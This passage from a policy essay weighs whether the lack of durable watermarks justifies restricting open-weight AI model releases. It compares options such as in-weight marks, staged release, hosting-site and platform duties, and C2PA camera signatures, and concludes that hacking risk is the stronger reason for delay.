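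In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared language models on a common index on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned its developers from releasing weights, the best open model would still have been Kimi. If only China had imposed such a ban, and Ergo was the next-best open model, offenders would have been set back about three months.

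Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

A lag of three to ten months does little to limit deception by text. Writing a scam e-mail or a fake product review doesn't require the best model available, and open models could write both convincingly long before 2026. A pause on open releases would still leave offenders with the models already released.

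Newer models could matter more for video and cloned voices, where small flaws still give some fakes away. All the figures above measure language models or general capability, so they don't show how far open video or voice generators trail closed ones. A government that wanted to limit releases because of deepfakes would need to measure that gap first.

### What people do with open models

The best evidence of harm from open models concerns sexual images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual deepfakes of adults, though they found little in some other areas. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once they share the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill can use it.

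A watermark also does little to prevent these harms, because they don't depend on deceiving anyone. A mark might help police tell synthetic abuse images from photographs of real children who need rescue, but many people who make the synthetic ones already use modified models, which may have lost any mark. Closed services help mainly by refusing to make such pictures. The evidence therefore supports restricting some image models, but mostly because open release removes the refusals, not because it removes the marks.

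The evidence is weaker for fraud and political deception. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. It is hard to trace a fake to an open model, because a missing mark doesn't show where a video came from and a model on a private computer leaves no logs with a provider. Counts of traced cases will therefore probably understate the role of open models.

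Download figures, on the other hand, can lead people to overestimate how much open models are used for deception. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads for the larger gpt-oss model, and Özcan and colleagues count thousands of models on Hugging Face that their makers "uncensored" by removing the safeguards. These numbers show that open models are easy to get, but they don't measure how many people use them to deceive. Many of the British political fakes carried marks from commercial generators such as Grok and Sora, so their makers evidently hadn't needed an open model.

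### Comparing the options

Governments can do several things short of a ban, and can combine them.

| Policy | What it would catch | Cost to openness | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept partial coverage | Careless users of marked services | None | Regulators of hosted services |
| Require marks in the weights | People who run new models unmodified | Moderate | A regulator that tests models before release |
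| Stage or withhold release | Misuse of new models while access stays restricted | High | Governments, within their own territory |
| Duties on model-hosting sites | Casual users of models built for abuse | Low to moderate | Regulators of a few large sites |
| Duties on social platforms | Widely shared fakes from any model | Low | Regulators of platforms |
| Authenticate genuine recordings | Fakes that people present as real recordings | None for models, some for photographers' privacy | Regulators of device makers and platforms |

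Regulators who accept partial coverage can still make sure that every commercial service marks its output, including services built on open weights. This would leave out people who run models at home, but it would cover the much larger number who use an app.

### Requiring marks in the weights

A regulator could require developers to train a mark into a model before release, and could test whether it survives a standard set of modifications. Some tools for this exist. *OpenMarkX* (2025), for example, describes a platform for adding such marks to open models and evaluating them, mainly for text. It is hard to decide how strict the test should be. Few or no current models will pass if the regulator requires the mark to survive fine-tuning. If it only tests unmodified models, many will pass, but anyone can then remove the mark by fine-tuning and share the result.

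Such a rule would be hardest on the most transparent projects. Methods such as GaussMark and OpenStamp work only while the original weights stay secret. A developer that publishes intermediate versions of its model, which researchers use to study training, could reveal enough to expose the mark. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. A project like that would have to keep part of its work secret to comply, while a company that already publishes only the final weights would have to change little.

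The rule would also have to deal with modified models. Klyman and DiResta warned in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations that a marking mandate for all generative models could restrict how others adapt them, "hamstringing one of the major drivers of innovation". If a student fine-tunes a marked model on Finnish poetry and the mark fades, a strict rule would forbid her to upload it until she had restored the mark, which she couldn't do because only the original developer has the key. An exemption for her would also protect someone who erased the mark on purpose and claimed that fine-tuning had removed it.

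### Staging or withholding release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to progressively larger groups before it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered version, in which more capable models have to meet stricter safety conditions before anyone can download them. Staging is useful for dangers that a developer might not foresee, because early users can reveal them while the developer can still change its plans. It is less useful for marking, because the developer already knows that people will be able to run the model without the mark, and a trial period only delays this.

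Casper and colleagues discuss a partial alternative, split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. In principle, the developer could keep the last layer and the sampler on its server and watermark all the output, while users run and study the other layers. But the two computers would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down, and users might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The model would also stop working offline, so users would lose much of the value of open weights.

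### Duties on hosting sites and social platforms

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with GitHub, argues for sharing responsibility among everyone who handles an open model. To counter sexual deepfakes, for example, developers can screen their training data, hosting sites can remove models tailored to make them, app makers can add detection and reporting tools, and social platforms can limit how far the images spread.

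Kapoor and colleagues also favour this approach. They think stopping the spread of general image models is "generally not feasible", since many run on a laptop or even a phone. They also think governments can and should act against models built specifically for abuse. Such models are easier to ban because they have few legitimate uses, and a site can often recognise them by how their makers advertise them.

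Removing a model from a large site doesn't make it unavailable. Harris describes GPT-4chan, which its maker trained to imitate a forum notorious for hate speech. People downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down, and it remained available elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues still consider takedowns a significant barrier for many casual offenders, who are also the people most likely to leave a watermark in place. Takedowns and watermarks therefore work mainly against the same people, and neither does much to stop an offender who is willing to search.

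Harris would go further and make hosting sites partly liable for misuse of the models they offer. This would give them a strong reason to act, but Casper and colleagues note that sites already struggle to identify the models that break their rules. A site that faced lawsuits but couldn't test every upload might remove thousands of harmless models along with the dangerous ones.

Social platforms can act on a fake without knowing which model made it, which is especially useful when the fake has no mark. Harris suggests that platforms withhold viral reach and advertising from an account until they confirm that it belongs to a real person. This would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, whatever software wrote the posts. It would also restrict honest people who want to stay anonymous, and it wouldn't stop a real person from posting a deepfake under their own name.

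### Authenticating genuine recordings

Another approach is to prove that real recordings are real, instead of trying to mark every fake. Harris recommends requiring phone makers to adopt C2PA, the standard for signed metadata, or something compatible. By late 2023, he reports, Leica had shipped the first camera with C2PA built in, and Sony, Canon and Nikon had adopted the standard. In outline, it works like this:

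1. The camera holds a secret signing key in protected hardware.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs it, along with details such as the time.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed record of each change.
4. A viewer's software checks the signatures with a public key and compares the fingerprint with the picture.

Open-weight models don't undermine camera signatures, because no generator can produce a valid signature without a camera's key. A forger can avoid a watermark, however, by using a generator that doesn't add one.

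The method also has a coverage problem, because a missing signature is weak evidence of a fake until most genuine pictures have one. Suppose that 10% of the pictures a newsroom receives are fakes and that no fake has a valid signature. If 5% of genuine pictures still have one when they arrive, an unsigned picture has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely more than the original 10%. If 95% do, the chance rises to 69%. Reaching 95% would require new phones for billions of people and platforms that preserve the metadata. X stripped it from all 200 images in the test described earlier.

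Someone could still photograph a high-quality fake on a screen, and the camera would sign the result. A signature also can't show that a caption is true or that nobody staged the scene. People might not believe a witness's genuine video of a police beating because her old phone didn't sign it.

Signatures are most useful when someone controls the whole path from recording to publication. A broadcaster can start signing its footage, and an election office its announcements, before others do.

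### Whether marking alone could justify a limit

Blocking a release helps watermarking only if offenders switch to tools that mark their output. In an invented example, suppose offenders would use a new open model to make 1,000 deceptive images. If a government blocks the model, they make 700 of the images with older open models, 100 with unmarked services and 200 with marked ones. If 70% of the marks survive, someone checks half of those, and half of the checks change the outcome, watermarking changes the outcome for 35 images, or 3.5% of the total.

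| Survival, checking and consequence | 200 images move to marked services | All 1,000 move |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50%, 50% | 35 | 175 |
| 90% each | 146 | 729 |

Raising all three rates to 90% would therefore roughly quadruple the benefit of the same ban and would also help against fakes that already come from marked services, so it makes sense to improve those rates first. The ban might have other benefits, since older models make less convincing fakes and closed services refuse some requests, but those benefits don't depend on watermarks.

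The governments and researchers who have seriously considered limiting open release have mostly been concerned with graver risks than unmarked output. Özcan and colleagues base their case for tiered release mainly on cyberattacks and biological weapons. In August 2026 the White House presented a plan for voluntary pre-release testing of the closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The plan exempted American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Nine days later, officials were preparing to include powerful open models, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026).

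Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that by the end of that month the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, over protests from Nvidia and other companies. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had decided against a ban. Zhou (2026) described in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* narrower measures in October, such as bans on government purchases, and a dispute over whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the output of American ones. The reported concerns were hacking and competition rather than unmarked content.

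Hacking is a more serious reason to withhold a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model at such tasks. A watermark would not stop these attacks, but delaying a model's open release by several months could give defenders time to repair their software with the help of better closed models.

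The lack of a durable watermark is too weak a reason by itself to withhold a model. If a model is already too dangerous to publish because of what it can do, the lack of a watermark hardly affects the decision. It could change the decision only in a close case, most plausibly for a video or voice generator much more convincing than any earlier open model.

Marking can justify milder conditions on open release. A government could ask developers to publish their generation software with a watermark switched on by default, and ask hosting sites to offer that version first. Anyone could still remove the mark, but people who never change default settings would keep it. Researchers, hospitals and small companies would lose almost nothing.
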